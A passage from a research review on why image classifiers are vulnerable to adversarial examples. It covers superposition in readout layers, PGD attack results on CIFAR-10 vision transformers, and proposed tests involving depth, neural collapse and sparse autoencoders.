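The close match is weaker evidence for feature overlap than it seems, because the predicted direction is also the gradient of the score difference, and PGD follows gradients. In a linear network, the predicted direction and the PGD direction would agree closely even if no features overlapped.

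The control experiments are better evidence. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the features became perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true class. With two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% to 11.1% as the number of classes rose from two to eight.

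Superposition may also explain why attacks transfer between networks, which Shamir and colleagues leave as an open problem. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, all the networks arranged their features in almost the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

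Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the readout. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and strengthened "ship". For each successful attack, they predicted such side effects on the other eight classes from the overlaps between readout directions. They compared these predictions with how strongly the pixel changes pushed each class's score. The table gives the network's accuracy and the average correlation between the predicted and measured effects, with a perturbation limit of 2/255.

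| Dimensions before the readout | Correlation | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlap in the readout clearly shaped the attacks in the narrow networks. With ten dimensions for ten classes, most of that overlap was gone, but PGD still fooled the network on about 85% of the images it normally classified correctly. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. The remaining vulnerability could also come from overlapping features in earlier layers, which this experiment did not control.

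### What these accounts imply about depth

If the fault lies in a tilted readout, misclassification can happen without any crossing layer. Tanay and Griffin's geometry applies directly to the last hidden layer, where the boundary between two classes is flat. Suppose an attack could move an activation freely and took the shortest path from its class mean to the boundary. It would cover this share of the distance to the other class mean:

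$$\tfrac12\cos^2\theta$$

With no tilt, the share is one half, so the activation reaches the boundary when it is equally far from both means. At a tilt of 45 degrees, the share is one quarter. In the two-unit readout from the comparison of attacks, the tilt was about 72 degrees and the share was 5%.

A tilted readout is consistent with the L1 and L2 examples that Pócoš and colleagues found among their original class near the output, and with the late change in the ResNet152 probes. But nobody has measured the deviation angle in those networks, so the tilt remains an inference. Measuring it would be easy because it requires only the readout weights and the class means.

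Neural collapse provides another way to test whether a tilted readout explains the adversarial examples that stay near their original class. A fully collapsed network always predicts the class whose mean is nearest in the last hidden layer, so every adversarial example must be nearer to the predicted class's mean than to its original class's mean. If the explanation is right, examples that stay near their original class should become rarer as training approaches collapse.

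The dimpled manifold model concerns pixels and final labels, so it applies less directly to depth. If the perturbations of PGD examples are mostly off-manifold, some layer must turn that movement into movement toward the wrong class before the examples gain wrong-class neighbours. Researchers could look for that layer by following on-manifold and off-manifold examples through the same network. Both attacks stop at the first error, so they should overshoot by similar amounts. On-manifold examples would probably gain wrong-class neighbours in earlier layers, because their changes resemble the predicted class.

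Superposition in the hidden layers would allow an adversarial example to cross toward the wrong class at an early layer. If many small changes add up to a pattern resembling a feature of the wrong class there, later layers will respond as if that feature were present. Feature counts in a ResNet18 suggest that most of the extra activity under PGD occurs in late layers, although they don't show which classes the features belong to.

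In a preliminary test on a 12-layer CLIP transformer, Stevinson and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a sum of features from a large learned dictionary. When they replaced the activations of attacked images with these approximations at layer 2, the network still misclassified 98% of the images, compared with 99% at layers 5 and 8 and 89% at layer 11. So the harmful part of the perturbation seems to consist largely of features in the dictionary, even at layer 2. But a dictionary of 49,152 features for 768 dimensions can approximate a very wide range of directions, and the test doesn't show when the activations came to resemble the wrong class.

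Overlap could also make some pairs of classes cross earlier than others. Suppose the readout directions of two classes have length 1 and a cosine of $c$, and a typical activation has length $a$ along its own class's direction. With equal biases, its distance to the boundary is

$$a\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

The distance from a class centre to the boundary is $0.71a$ for perpendicular classes and $0.45a$ when $c=0.6$. The distance between the class centres shrinks by the same factor, so the boundary stays halfway between them. By the overshoot argument, adversarial examples should then cross the boundary earlier under PGD when the classes are similar, but similarity should make little difference under the Carlini and Wagner attack.

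The amount of overlap differs between pairs of classes. In the CIFAR-10 transformers, "cat" and "dog" had similar directions, and the overall pattern was much the same across random starts. When Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on millions of images, its accuracy was close to 100% and the class directions were about equally spaced. If overlap causes adversarial examples to move differently for different pairs, those differences should shrink in such a network. The neighbour-ratio curves of Pócoš and colleagues vary by pair, but no one has compared them with the overlap between the two classes.
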